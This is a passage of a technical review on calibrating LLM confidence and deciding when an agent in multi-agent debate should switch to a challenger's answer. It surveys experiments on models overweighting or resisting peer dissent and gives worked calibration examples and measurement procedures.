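Two samples with both measures did better than eight with either one. This is useful for an agent whose provider doesn't release token probabilities.

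Confidence ratings tend to bunch together. In Kumaran's tests, Gemma 4 31B gave a rating of 100 to more than 98% of its answers on MMLU-Pro, so the ratings were of little use for distinguishing those answers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) recover finer differences by weighting the digits of a rating by their token probabilities. This made the ratings more useful for identifying reliable answers. The method needs no extra runs, but it does need access to the token probabilities.

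Another method, P(True), usually involves showing the model its own answer and reading the probability it gives to the word "True" (*When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, 2026). On 50 graduate-level science questions, Ding found that agreement had a rank correlation with correctness of 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance.

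### Stated confidence and commitment

Kumaran mainly asked whether stated confidence estimates correctness at all. Four models without extended reasoning answered multiple-choice questions and then, in a separate request, rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The earlier requests did not mention this choice.

Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. When the models expressed their confidence in phrases such as "highly likely", the AUROC for the choice was 0.05 to 0.26 higher than the AUROC for correctness across eight combinations of model and dataset. The median difference was 0.13, compared with 0.02 for calibrated answer-token probability.

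Such a gap could arise even if a model's confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness. If the model withholds every answer below some level of confidence, its confidence will almost perfectly predict its choice to answer or withhold. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. If the explanation were right, the remainder should have been noise. The remainder still predicted the choice in all eight cases, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. When Kumaran reversed the procedure, the remainder of token probability predicted both, with medians of 0.63 for the choice and 0.69 for correctness.

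The gap also appeared in 15 of 16 tests with reasoning models, and it persisted when the prompt no longer urged caution. In Gemma 4, a simple classifier using the model's internal activity just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar classifier for correctness reached only 0.66. Shifting that activity along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) had already found that stated confidence and token probability each help predict when a model abstains.

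The test of the remainder depends on token probability capturing nearly all the evidence about correctness, which is more plausible for models that don't reason at length. The results would also fit a model that misjudges its own accuracy, since it would both rate its mistaken answers highly and stand by them. Stated confidence does behave like a probability in one respect, since Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that it did not change with the penalty for a mistake.

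Which explanation is right matters little for the switching rule. Either way, an agent that uses its raw rating as c will resist switching most strongly when it is most committed to its answer, even if it has no better evidence.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

Calibration converts a raw confidence score into the fraction of answers with that score that are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy is expected calibration error. Answers are grouped into bands by confidence, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each band, weighted by the number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.99 and gets 80 right, and another 100 with confidence 0.70 and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.19 and 0.10, so the expected calibration error is 0.145.

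Temperature scaling corrects the scores with a single number, T. A developer collects questions with known answers and records the log-probability the model gives each option. The developer then divides these by T and converts them back into probabilities that add up to one. After trying different values of T, the developer keeps the one whose scaled scores best match accuracy and applies it to new questions. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence in its chosen option and a T below 1 raises it, but neither changes which option the model chooses.

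On a two-option question, this amounts to dividing the log-odds by T. Take a raw score of 0.99 and a T of 3.3, the value in the experiment by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues on city latitudes:

1. The odds are 0.99/0.01, or 99 to 1, so the log-odds are 4.60.
2. Dividing by 3.3 gives 1.39.
3. Log-odds of 1.39 are odds of about 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80.

Suppose a challenger with a reliability of 0.85 disagrees. An agent using the raw score would still be 95% sure of its answer and would keep it. If it used the scaled score instead, it should switch, because the challenger's answer would have a 58% chance of being correct.

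The result depends on the number of options. If there are four options and the other three share the remaining 0.01 equally, the same temperature lowers 0.99 to 0.65.

A single temperature can't correct every pattern of error. In the example with 200 answers, a T of 3.3 fixes the scores of 0.99 but turns 0.70 into 0.56, slightly below the true 0.60. Beta calibration is more flexible. It converts a raw score p into

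calibrated log-odds = a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + d,

where a, b and d come from the labelled questions. Temperature scaling is the special case in which a and b both equal 1/T and d is zero.

No calibration method can add information that the raw score lacks. If a model is right 66% of the time when it reports 95% confidence and 58% of the time when it reports 70%, calibration converts those reports to 66% and 58%. In both cases, the agent should switch to the answer of a challenger that is right 70% of the time.

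### When the same error affects both agents

If both agents' log-odds are too large by the same factor, T, the agent can compare the raw scores on a two-option question, because log-odds(q)/T > log-odds(c)/T is equivalent to q > c. The table shows how different corrections affect the decision when the agent reports 95% and the challenger 98%.

| Agent's T | Challenger's T | c | q | Chance the challenger is right | Decision |
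|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 72% | Switch |
| 2 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 62% | Switch |
| 1.2 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 24% | Keep |

Even when the decision stays the same, the probability changes, which matters when one mistake is worse than the other. If switching wrongly is twice as bad as wrongly refusing to switch, the agent should switch only when the challenger has more than a 67% chance of being right. It would then switch in the first row but not in the second.

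When the agents use different models, as in the third row, raw scores can favor the wrong agent. Scores from copies of one model are safer to compare, but only if the copies work from similar prompts. Kim and Kang's results show that changing the instructions can put the same model's token scores on a different scale. Two copies with different roles may therefore need separate corrections.

### Estimating the challenger's reliability

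The most direct estimate of q is the challenger's record on similar questions, but a precise estimate requires many questions. If the challenger got 85 of 100 right, its true reliability could plausibly be from 77% to 91%, so an agent with 80% confidence can't be sure that the challenger is more reliable. With 850 right out of 1,000, the range narrows to 83% to 87%.

Extreme results from small samples also call for caution. If a challenger got nine out of ten answers right and nothing else is known about it, a standard correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, giving 10/12, or about 83%. An agent with 85% confidence should then keep its answer, although it would have switched based on the raw rate of 90%.

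The challenger's own confidence can show whether it is more or less likely than usual to be right. The developer can combine this confidence with the record by multiplying the odds from the record by the likelihood ratio of the rating. For example, a challenger might be right on 80% of chemistry questions and give a high rating to 70% of its correct answers and 35% of its wrong ones. A high rating then doubles the odds from 4 to 8, so q is 0.89. A low rating reduces q to 0.65. If the developer has already calibrated the ratings on chemistry questions, the ratings reflect the record, and multiplying by its odds would count the record twice.

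Asking the focal agent to rate the challenger's answer is less promising. When Kim and Kang gave models answers to rate, the models' ratings barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and the models tended to favor their own mistakes.

A common error is to compare the agent's confidence on one question with the challenger's average accuracy over all questions. Suppose two agents answer 600 easy questions and 300 hard ones, each with two options, and their errors are independent within each group.

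| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's accuracy | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Challenger's accuracy | 95% | 50% | 80% |

If the agent knows its accuracy on each group but uses 80% as q throughout, it will keep its answers to easy questions and switch on hard ones, which is the wrong choice in both cases. It will get 690 questions right, fewer than the 720 it would get by ignoring the challenger. If it used the challenger's accuracy on each group, it would get 750 right.

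The mistake is easy to make because questions that lower the agent's confidence are often hard for the challenger too. A developer can reduce the problem by measuring the challenger's accuracy separately on questions where the agent's confidence is low, medium and high.

### CONCAT's signal

CONCAT's signal is the challenger's confidence multiplied by one minus the similarity of the two answers. It differs from the challenger's confidence alone only when dissenting answers partly overlap, as computer programs can. To measure the similarity of two programs, Ma and colleagues list the kinds of element in each, such as loops and comparisons, and divide the number of kinds the programs share by the number that appear in at least one of them.

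This similarity doesn't measure whether two programs do the same thing. If two programs are identical except that one adds 1 where the other adds 2, they contain the same kinds of element, so their similarity is 1 even if only one of them is correct. A program that uses a loop can also look very different from one that calls itself, even when both are correct.

The product also can't be used as the probability that the challenger is right. Suppose a challenger is right 80% of the time and its program has a similarity of 0.44 to the agent's. The product is 0.8 × (1 − 0.44), or 0.448. Since this is below 0.5, the exact formula treats the challenger as less reliable than a coin flip, so the challenger's dissent raises the agent's confidence from 80% to 83%. With q set to 0.8, the agent's confidence would fall to 50%.

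In a test by Ma and colleagues, the signal predicted which exchanges would correct a wrong answer, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86. But the test counted answers only as the same or different, so it provides no evidence about partial overlap. Some of the signal's success probably came from disagreement alone, because agents with the same answer always scored zero, and a peer that repeats a wrong answer is unlikely to correct it.

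A developer would do better to use similarity as one input to calibration. They could run both programs on the same tests, count them as disagreeing only when their results differ, and measure how often the challenger is right at each level of similarity. When answers have several parts, the agent can apply the rule to only the parts that differ.

### Comparing confidence across models

Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, put different models' confidence on a common scale before combining it. They fitted a separate beta calibration for each model on labelled questions kept out of the final test. They tested 30 pairs of open models on five benchmarks, using both token probabilities and stated confidence.

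In their main method, two agents exchange their reasoning once. Each keeps its first answer unless the exchange raises its log-odds by more than a threshold learned from the labelled questions. If the resulting answers differ, the system chooses the one with the higher calibrated confidence and gives it the posterior from the switching rule. If the answers agree, the system adds the two agents' log-odds.

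The combined confidence separated right from wrong answers better than the best single model's confidence did. Accuracy changed much less, from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 3.4, depending on the benchmark and the confidence measure. Most of the benefit seems to come from combining calibrated confidence rather than from the exchange. Elahi and colleagues describe their method as much less effective without the exchange, but in their results the median loss in their main measure of confidence quality was only 0.08 percentage points with token probabilities and 0.45 with stated confidence.

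The combined probabilities were still too high, so Elahi and colleagues multiplied the final log-odds by a discount factor fitted to the labelled questions. The median factor was 0.65, equivalent to a temperature of about 1.5. The discount nearly halved the calibration error without changing any answers. If the agent is 80% confident and the challenger is 90% reliable, the median discount would lower the probability that the challenger is right from 69% to 63%.

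The discount has been attributed to shared errors, which do make agreement less convincing. But when the agents disagree, shared errors make the more reliable agent *more* likely to be right, as calculated earlier. The fitted discount may mostly reflect cases where the agents agree and questions on which both can be wrong. A developer who needs accurate probabilities after a disagreement should therefore fit the discount on disagreements alone.

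### A procedure for estimating c and q

Estimation starts with labelled questions like those the agents will face. Both agents answer each question separately, with the prompts they will use in practice, and the evaluator records their answers and confidence scores. Several hundred questions are a reasonable minimum; Kumaran set aside 500 or 1,000 per dataset for calibration. The questions should resemble those the agents will face because calibration can fail on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averaged the ratings of samples that agreed and found a calibration error of 17.6 points on familiar kinds of question and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones.

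About half of the questions should go to fitting a calibration for each model. Temperature scaling is a sensible choice when there are few questions, and beta calibration when there are more.

The next step is to check how often the challenger is right when the two models disagree on the remaining questions. That rate should match the posterior, rather than c or q. If c is 80% and q is 90%, for example, the challenger should be right in about 180 of the 260 disagreements expected in 1,000 questions. Anything from 165 to 195 would be consistent with the estimates. If the challenger were right in only 120, the agent should keep its answer, however well calibrated both models look overall.

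The last step is to work out how far the estimates can be off before the decision changes. If only one is wrong, the decision to switch holds until the agent's confidence c rises to q or the challenger's reliability q falls to c. If c is too low and q too high by the same amount in log-odds, the decision holds until the two meet, at odds of √(odds(c) × odds(q)).

| Estimated c | Estimated q | Gap in log-odds | Probability at which they meet |
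|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.79 | 0.786 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.857 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.826 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.961 |

The same check works for the temperature. In the worked conversion, the agent's raw score of 0.99 falls below the challenger's 0.85 after scaling only if T is above 2.65. If the labelled questions are consistent with any T from 2.5 to 4, they don't settle whether the agent should switch.

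Mistakes close to the threshold do little harm. If c is 0.80 and q is really 0.79, an agent that switches at every disagreement loses one correct answer per 100 questions, compared with 20 if q is really 0.60.

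## How language models respond to dissent, measured against the rule

Good estimates of c and q help only if the model acts on them. Testing this requires knowing the model's confidence before the dissent, the reliability it attributes to the challenger, and its final answer. Most experiments on peer pressure leave out the challenger's reliability, so they measure how often models yield but not whether yielding was justified.

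### Switching points for a single adviser

The city-latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues supplies all of this information. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, two-option questions such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3, and measured its confidence as the temperature-scaled probability of the answer token. A second prompt introduced an adviser, described as another language model with the same training data. The adviser gave the same answer, the opposite answer or, as a control, no visible answer. Its stated accuracy ranged from 50%, which is chance level, to 100%.

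The second prompt either included the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Unlike people, who remember what they have just answered, a language model has access to its earlier answer only if the prompt contains it. The researchers could therefore measure how the model weighed advice without its first answer.

When its answer was hidden, Gemma nearly always followed opposing advice if its confidence was below a certain level, and resisted it much more above that level. The table compares the confidence at which Gemma switched half the time with the confidence at which it should stop switching under the rule. The last two columns convert these figures into the log-odds that the dissent should subtract and the log-odds it appears to have subtracted.

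| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switching point under the rule | Gemma's switching point | Log-odds the dissent should subtract | Log-odds it appears to subtract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0 | 1.21 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 2.44 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 3.18 |

Gemma treated the coin-flip adviser as if it were right 77% of the time, and the 60% adviser as if it were right 92% of the time. With a real adviser, such errors would make an agent much less accurate. Suppose an agent is 70% sure of its answers to 1,000 two-option questions and switches whenever a coin-flip adviser disagrees. They disagree on 500 questions, and the agent's first answer is right on 350 of those. After switching, it gets only 150 of them right, and its overall accuracy falls from 70% to 50%.

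Averaged over all levels of stated accuracy, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would. Supporting advice changed it only 1.10 times as much, so a general tendency to overweight advice doesn't explain the result. The average also understates how much Gemma overreacted to weak advisers who disagreed. A model that is 92% sure should still be 88% sure after an adviser with a stated accuracy of 60% disagrees, but Gemma was as likely to switch as to stay in that case.

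The adviser was fictitious and disagreed whether or not the model was right. A model with strong evidence for its answer might therefore have doubted the adviser's stated accuracy, but that doubt would have made it yield less. The remark about shared training data doesn't explain the result either, because shared errors leave the switching threshold for a single challenger at c.

### How one model can be too yielding and too stubborn

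Gemma followed opposing advice in 39.2% of cases when its own answer was visible to it and in 85.0% when the answer was hidden. Two other models showed a similar drop, but GPT-4o followed opposing advice at nearly the same rate in both conditions.

| Model | Switches with its answer hidden | Switches with its answer shown | Effect of opposing advice relative to Bayes' rule, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
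| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | Not measured |

Gemma became more confident when it was shown its own answer, even without any advice. In that control condition, its confidence was 21 percentage points above what its first answer warranted, and it never changed its answer. To test whether the model was merely copying the displayed answer, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even and displayed the wrong number as its earlier choice. It corrected the answer in 74.5% of cases, so it was still using the question.

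The boost depended on how the prompt attributed the displayed answer. When the answer was attributed to another model, Gemma switched about as often as when it was hidden, 33.2% against 31.3% across all types of advice. The boost therefore looks like the bonus for one's own opinion that Elga's horse-race argument rules out.

The two biases act on different parts of the calculation:

new log-odds = log-odds(c) + boost for own answer − weight given to the dissent.

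Under the rule, the boost is zero and the weight is log-odds(q). Gemma gave advice too much weight whether or not it could see its first answer. Showing the answer added a boost to Gemma's confidence in it, so that confidence could end up too low or too high after opposing advice. On average, it was 30 points too low with the answer hidden and 9 points too high with it shown. GPT-4o's confidence was 31 points too low with the answer hidden and 25 points too low with it shown, so the boost was too weak to offset the excess weight.

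A developer can't rely on the second bias to fix the first, because no single boost would move all of Gemma's switching points to where the rule puts them. The boost would have to be 1.21 for the 50% adviser, 2.04 for the 60% adviser and 2.33 for the 70% adviser.

People tend to be too stubborn. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants gave advice less weight than was optimal under a Bayesian model, and they favored their own judgment even when the adviser was more competent. People know their own first answers, so it is fairer to compare them with models that can see theirs.

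### Separating reconsideration from yielding

Gemma's control prompts accounted for changes unrelated to the advice, as did the GPT-4o experiment by Hao and colleagues. In the GPT-4o experiment, 2,436 of 5,200 agents (47%) changed their answers after seeing their peers' answers. But 1,342 of those agents had also changed when they reconsidered alone, though not always to the same answer. Among agents that had kept their answers when they reconsidered alone, 29% adopted a peer's answer.

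Other models differed widely in how often they changed their answers when reconsidering alone, so a raw count of changes would rank their responses to dissent wrongly. On the MMLU-Pro questions where its copies disagreed, Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its answers when it reconsidered alone and only 48% when it saw its peers' answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% when it reconsidered alone. The prompt's wording also affected how often GPT-4o changed its answers on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, from 8.8% when told to answer again to 16.7% when told to reconsider.

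How often the agents that held steady alone switched answers depended heavily on how many peers agreed with them. The table shows the number of switches from a correct answer to a peer's wrong one, and from a wrong answer to the correct one when at least one peer had it.

| Peers who shared the agent's answer, out of four | Correct agents that adopted a wrong answer | Wrong agents that adopted the correct answer |
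|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 34.0% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 18.9% |

GPT-4o agents were less likely to switch when peers supported their answer, as they should be. Among agents with at least one peer on their side, those with wrong answers switched more often than those with correct ones, so GPT-4o had some ability to distinguish answers worth keeping. Hao and colleagues derived the agents' confidence from token probabilities and found that it differed only modestly between correct and wrong answers, and between agents that switched and agents that stayed. A statistical model given only the peers' votes predicted harmful switches as well as one also given the agent's confidence, with an AUROC of 0.784.

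Under the rule, the agent's confidence should matter as much as the challenger's reliability. GPT-4o may have neglected its confidence, or the measure of confidence may have been too crude to show an effect. The sample contained only questions on which copies of the same model disagreed, which probably excluded most of the answers the model was sure of.

Hao and colleagues then tried to prevent harmful switches. They predicted which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and gave the top 20% a prompt that encouraged independence. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. In another test, they used the answer key to select agents that had started with the correct answer and were at high risk of abandoning it. The same kind of prompt then raised accuracy by 14.6 points.

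### Peers without a track record

Hussain and Nielbo tested their 23 models with scripted peers that always gave a wrong answer when the model's own answer had been right. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, harder science questions from GPQA, and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering options. The table shows how often the models switched from a correct answer to their peers' wrong one.

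| What the peers said | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gives a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three give it and one gives the correct answer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four give it in plain statements | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four give it and say they are absolutely certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four give it with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

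Peers that claimed to be absolutely certain were less persuasive than peers that simply stated the answer. This was true for at least 21 of the 23 models on each of the three tests. Hussain and Nielbo suggest that models treat professed certainty as a reason for suspicion. That can be sensible, because a claim of certainty is evidence only if the peer is right more often when it makes one. A developer who passes a challenger's calibrated confidence to the focal agent should still check how the agent responds to the wording, since an emphatic phrase may make the challenger less persuasive.

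The one-line reason was only that the answer fit the standard interpretation. It made the models slightly more likely to yield on average, but on MMLU it did so for just 14 of the 23 models. Reasoning about the particular question is more persuasive, even when it is wrong. Hao and colleagues tested this on 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. A bare wrong answer persuaded GPT-4o 64% of the time, and a plausible but false argument 87%. The argument raised the rate from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. Compared with a bare answer, filler that resembled reasoning but solved nothing lowered DeepSeek's rate to 12% but raised GPT-4o's to 78%, so GPT-4o was responding to something other than the evidence in the filler.

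The peers in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment had no stated reliability, so the rule doesn't determine how often the models should have yielded to them. Suppose a model assumes that four unanimous peers are each right 60% of the time on four-option questions. If their errors are independent and evenly spread, the model should switch unless it is more than 99.3% sure of its answer. If the peers are copies that always agree, it should switch only when it is less than 60% sure. The 22.8% rate on MMLU could therefore be too high or too low, depending on what the model had reason to believe about its peers.

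The differences between the tests are at least in the direction the rule implies. The table gives the models' average resistance and receptivity to four unanimous peers, without any special prompt.

| Test | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| GPQA | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA | 17.8% | 94.3% |

The models yielded more on tests where they were less accurate. The same was true across the 57 subjects in MMLU, where yielding and accuracy had a correlation of −0.92. More accurate models also yielded less, but the number of parameters a model used made no difference. An agent that follows the rule would show the same pattern.

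### Moving the threshold and adding evidence

Hussain and Nielbo tried six ways of making models less willing to follow wrong peers. They measured how much each one changed resistance and receptivity, in percentage points. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the share of disagreements in which the focal agent must be right for the method to raise accuracy, among disagreements where either the agent or its unanimous peers are right.

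| Method | Change to the prompt | Resistance on MMLU | Receptivity on MMLU | Share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | One of the four peers gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 | 71% |
| Question Distillation | Focus on the question and ignore how peers framed their answers | +5.1 | −5.8 | 53% |
| Empowered Persona | Act as a confident, independent expert | +4.5 | −9.5 | 68% |
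| Reflection | Reconsider the question on its own merits | +7.9 | −15.3 | 66% |
| Anchored Reconsideration | Change only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 | 69% |
| Reasoning first | Work through the question before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 | None |

The first five methods all traded receptivity for resistance. On each of the three tests, their averages and the result without any method fell close to a straight line when receptivity was plotted against resistance. Hussain and Nielbo wrote Anchored Reconsideration to avoid favoring either side, but it also fell near that line.

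These prompts seem to move the model's switching threshold without helping it tell good dissent from bad. Suppose a model is 75% sure of each of 1,000 answers and cannot tell the 750 correct ones from the 250 wrong ones. If it switches to its peers' answer 40% of the time, it keeps 60% of its correct answers (its resistance) and gives up 40% of its wrong ones (its receptivity). A prompt that makes it switch only 30% of the time changes these to 70% and 30%.

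Now suppose the model works through each question again and finds a fault in 80% of its wrong answers, but also mistakenly finds one in 20% of its correct answers. If it switches only when it finds a fault, resistance and receptivity both rise to 80%, because checking its work gives it evidence that its peers' answers didn't contain.

The results for reasoning fit this account. The gains from reasoning over all of MMLU were small enough to be chance. But on the 20 subjects where a model can usually derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, resistance rose from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. On the 37 subjects that depend mainly on recall, neither changed by more than 1.3 points. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing signs of the pattern, so the result is less convincing than if they had predicted it. However, a rater who knew only their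 written criterion sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

On GPQA and SimpleQA, the reasoning prompt had a similar effect to the other prompts, raising resistance by 4.7 and 5.9 points, respectively, and lowering receptivity by 10.0 and 7.3. Models can't work out the facts in SimpleQA by reasoning. They can reason through GPQA's questions, but these models answered only 37% of them correctly, so their derivations were often wrong. An agent that trusts a faulty derivation will defend its mistake more firmly. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up the answer or running a tool would help where reasoning fails, but they did not test this.

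### Peer identity and allies

A peer's identity should affect the decision only if it is evidence of how reliable the peer is or how independent its errors are. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested this with 12 open-weight models and seven peers that all gave the same wrong answer. The peers were labeled as members of the model's own group or of another one, where the groups were AI systems and humans, different model families, or simply "Blue" and "Green". Some trials added an ally, another peer that gave the correct answer.

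The table shows how often the models adopted the majority's wrong answer, averaged over the three kinds of group. Without labels or an ally, they did so 13.3% of the time.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Correct ally from the model's own group | Correct ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

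The color labels had the largest effect, although they carried no information about reliability. Models in Group Blue followed a majority from Group Green 4.2% of the time. Models followed a majority from other model families 6.9% of the time, about half as often as they followed unlabeled peers, even though the evidence on shared errors slightly favors a majority from another family. A human majority was about as persuasive as an unlabeled one.

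These differences are modest, and the increase for own-group majorities is less certain than the decrease for outsiders. The majority was always wrong, so the experiment can't show how many correct answers the models would have rejected because they came from the other group.

An ally supports the agent's own answer, so it should make the agent less willing to switch. In these trials, an ally from the majority's group made no difference, and an ally from the other group made models more likely to follow a wrong majority from the models' own group. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, by contrast, where allies had no group labels, replacing one of four wrong peers with a correct one cut yielding on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%, though part of that drop must come from having one fewer wrong peer. Soffer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a single correct ally made most models more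 likely to follow the majority, so the value of an ally seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

When the models reasoned before answering, they followed unlabeled wrong majorities only 6.7% of the time, and most of the differences between groups disappeared. Credentials had a stronger effect than group membership. In trials without reasoning, peers labeled "safety-aligned" persuaded the models 19.6% of the time, while peers described as not safety-aligned persuaded them 6.2% of the time. Safety training is weak evidence of whether an agent knows the answer to a science question. A developer who wants the focal agent to use q should therefore give it the challenger's record on similar questions and leave out labels that don't bear on accuracy.

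### Choosing well when the probabilities are known

A model may depart from the rule because it misjudges c and q or because it uses them badly. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) comes closer to isolating the second problem. The researchers wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a task, check the result or do the work itself. The prompt states how the partner performs and what each action costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step.

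GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally in 99.0% of decisions and made all three decisions correctly in 314 of the 324 scenarios. The other six models ranged from 80.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 93.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The weaker models often responded to evidence in the right direction but went too far. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep the basic contract after a partner succeeded and move to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 instead chose the performance contract after a success and a more protective guaranteed contract after a failure. An experiment that checked only whether they became more cautious after a failure would have counted both models as correct.

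Most models also paid for information they didn't need. In 32 scenarios the best choice was not to test the partner's work, but Sonnet bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini in 26. Across all seven models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have improved the next decision. Asking a challenger whose reliability is below c is the same kind of mistake when the only aim is to choose an answer.

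In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact posterior probabilities. This corrected some errors but introduced new ones. Calculating a probability and acting on it seem to be partly separate skills, so an agent given the correct posterior may still choose badly.

Sol's score shows that a strong model can make nearly optimal decisions about an unreliable partner when the prompt describes that partner precisely. It doesn't show that Sol switches answers when it should. In these scenarios, no partner disputed an answer the model had already committed to, so the boost that Gemma gave its own answers was unlikely to appear. The model also didn't have to estimate its own confidence, which it would need to do before comparing c with q.

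### How to plot a model's switching threshold

A developer can measure a model's threshold with a simulated challenger and about 2,000 two-option questions with known answers. The questions should range from easy to very hard so the model's confidence varies.

1. Ask the model each question in a new conversation, and record its answer and the probability of the answer token. Use 500 questions to fit a temperature, and apply it to the rest to get c.
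2. Choose several levels of q, such as 55%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%. At each level, have a random number generator decide whether the challenger answers each question correctly, with probability q. Keep the questions on which the challenger and the model disagree.
3. In a new conversation, show the model the question, its own answer and the challenger's answer. State that the challenger is right on q of such questions, and ask for a final answer without reasoning.
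4. For each q, group the disagreements by c and plot the share in which the model switches. Find the value of c at which this share is 50%.
5. Plot the results on a graph with log-odds(c) on the horizontal axis and log-odds(q) on the vertical axis. The rule is the diagonal line where the two are equal.

Stated confidence would be a poor choice for the first step because it partly reflects the commitment that Kumaran measured, which will predict switching whether or not the model's threshold is sensible. For a reasoning model, agreement among repeated samples is a better measure than token probability.

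The simulated challenger is right as often as its stated reliability implies, unlike the fictitious adviser. If the model is right 75% of the time, the remaining 1,500 questions produce about 675 disagreements with a challenger that is right 60% of the time and 450 with one that is right 90% of the time. A group of 100 disagreements is enough to estimate the share of switches to within about ten percentage points. Two highly reliable agents seldom disagree, so the upper right of the graph needs more questions.

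| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Points on the diagonal | The model follows the switching rule |
| Points below the diagonal | It switches to challengers that are less reliable than its own answer |
| Points a constant distance above the diagonal | It favors its own answer by a fixed factor |
| Points on a line through the origin, twice as steep as the diagonal | It uses the CONCAT threshold |
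| Points on a vertical line | It ignores the challenger's reliability |
| A share of switches that doesn't vary with c | It ignores its own confidence |

Gemma's three points with its answer hidden are all below the diagonal, and the line through them is less than half as steep. Small differences in the adviser's stated accuracy greatly changed how confident Gemma had to be to keep its own answer.

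Two controls help explain a departure from the diagonal. Repeating the third step without the model's own answer shows how much the model favors an answer for being its own. Repeating it without the challenger's answer shows how often the model changes its answer when there is no dissent. The developer can also replace the stated percentage with a list of the challenger's past results to test whether the model can estimate q itself.

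Because the correct answers are known, the same data give the model's resistance and receptivity. A developer can rerun the test with a new prompt and compare both figures. If one rises and the other falls, the prompt has probably just moved the threshold. If both rise, the model has become better at telling which of the two answers is correct.

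## Using the rule in multi-agent debate

A developer can apply the switching rule at three points in a debate: when a program chooses which peers each agent reads, when an agent revises its answer, and when a program chooses among the final answers. CONCAT, the system published with the higher threshold, uses confidence to choose which peers each agent reads and lets the language model decide whether to switch answers.

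### Three places to apply the rule

Controlling whose messages each agent reads saves tokens, and it protects agents that yield too easily, because they never see messages from weak challengers. But the program has to judge a message before the agent reads it, so it will withhold a sound argument made by a challenger with a poor record.

Putting the rule in the agent's prompt lets it weigh the challenger's argument as well as the answer. The prompt can state both agents' calibrated reliability and tell the agent to switch when the challenger's is higher. But the agent may not comply, as Gemma's overreaction to weak advisers showed.

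A program that chooses between the answers follows the rule exactly, and the agents don't have to read each other's messages. If the agent is right 80% of the time and the challenger 90%, the program gives 900 correct answers in 1,000, compared with 830 if the agent reads every message but switches in only 30% of disagreements. A developer can also inspect each decision afterwards. However, the program can use only evidence expressed as a number, and it needs answers it can compare, which rules out most essays and plans.

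For questions with short answers, it is probably best for the agents to check one another's arguments and report the results, and for a program to combine those results with c and q.

### How CONCAT organizes a debate

In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, five agents answer a question independently, each in a role written for the subject. A program groups agents with the same or similar answers and makes the most confident member of each group its leader.

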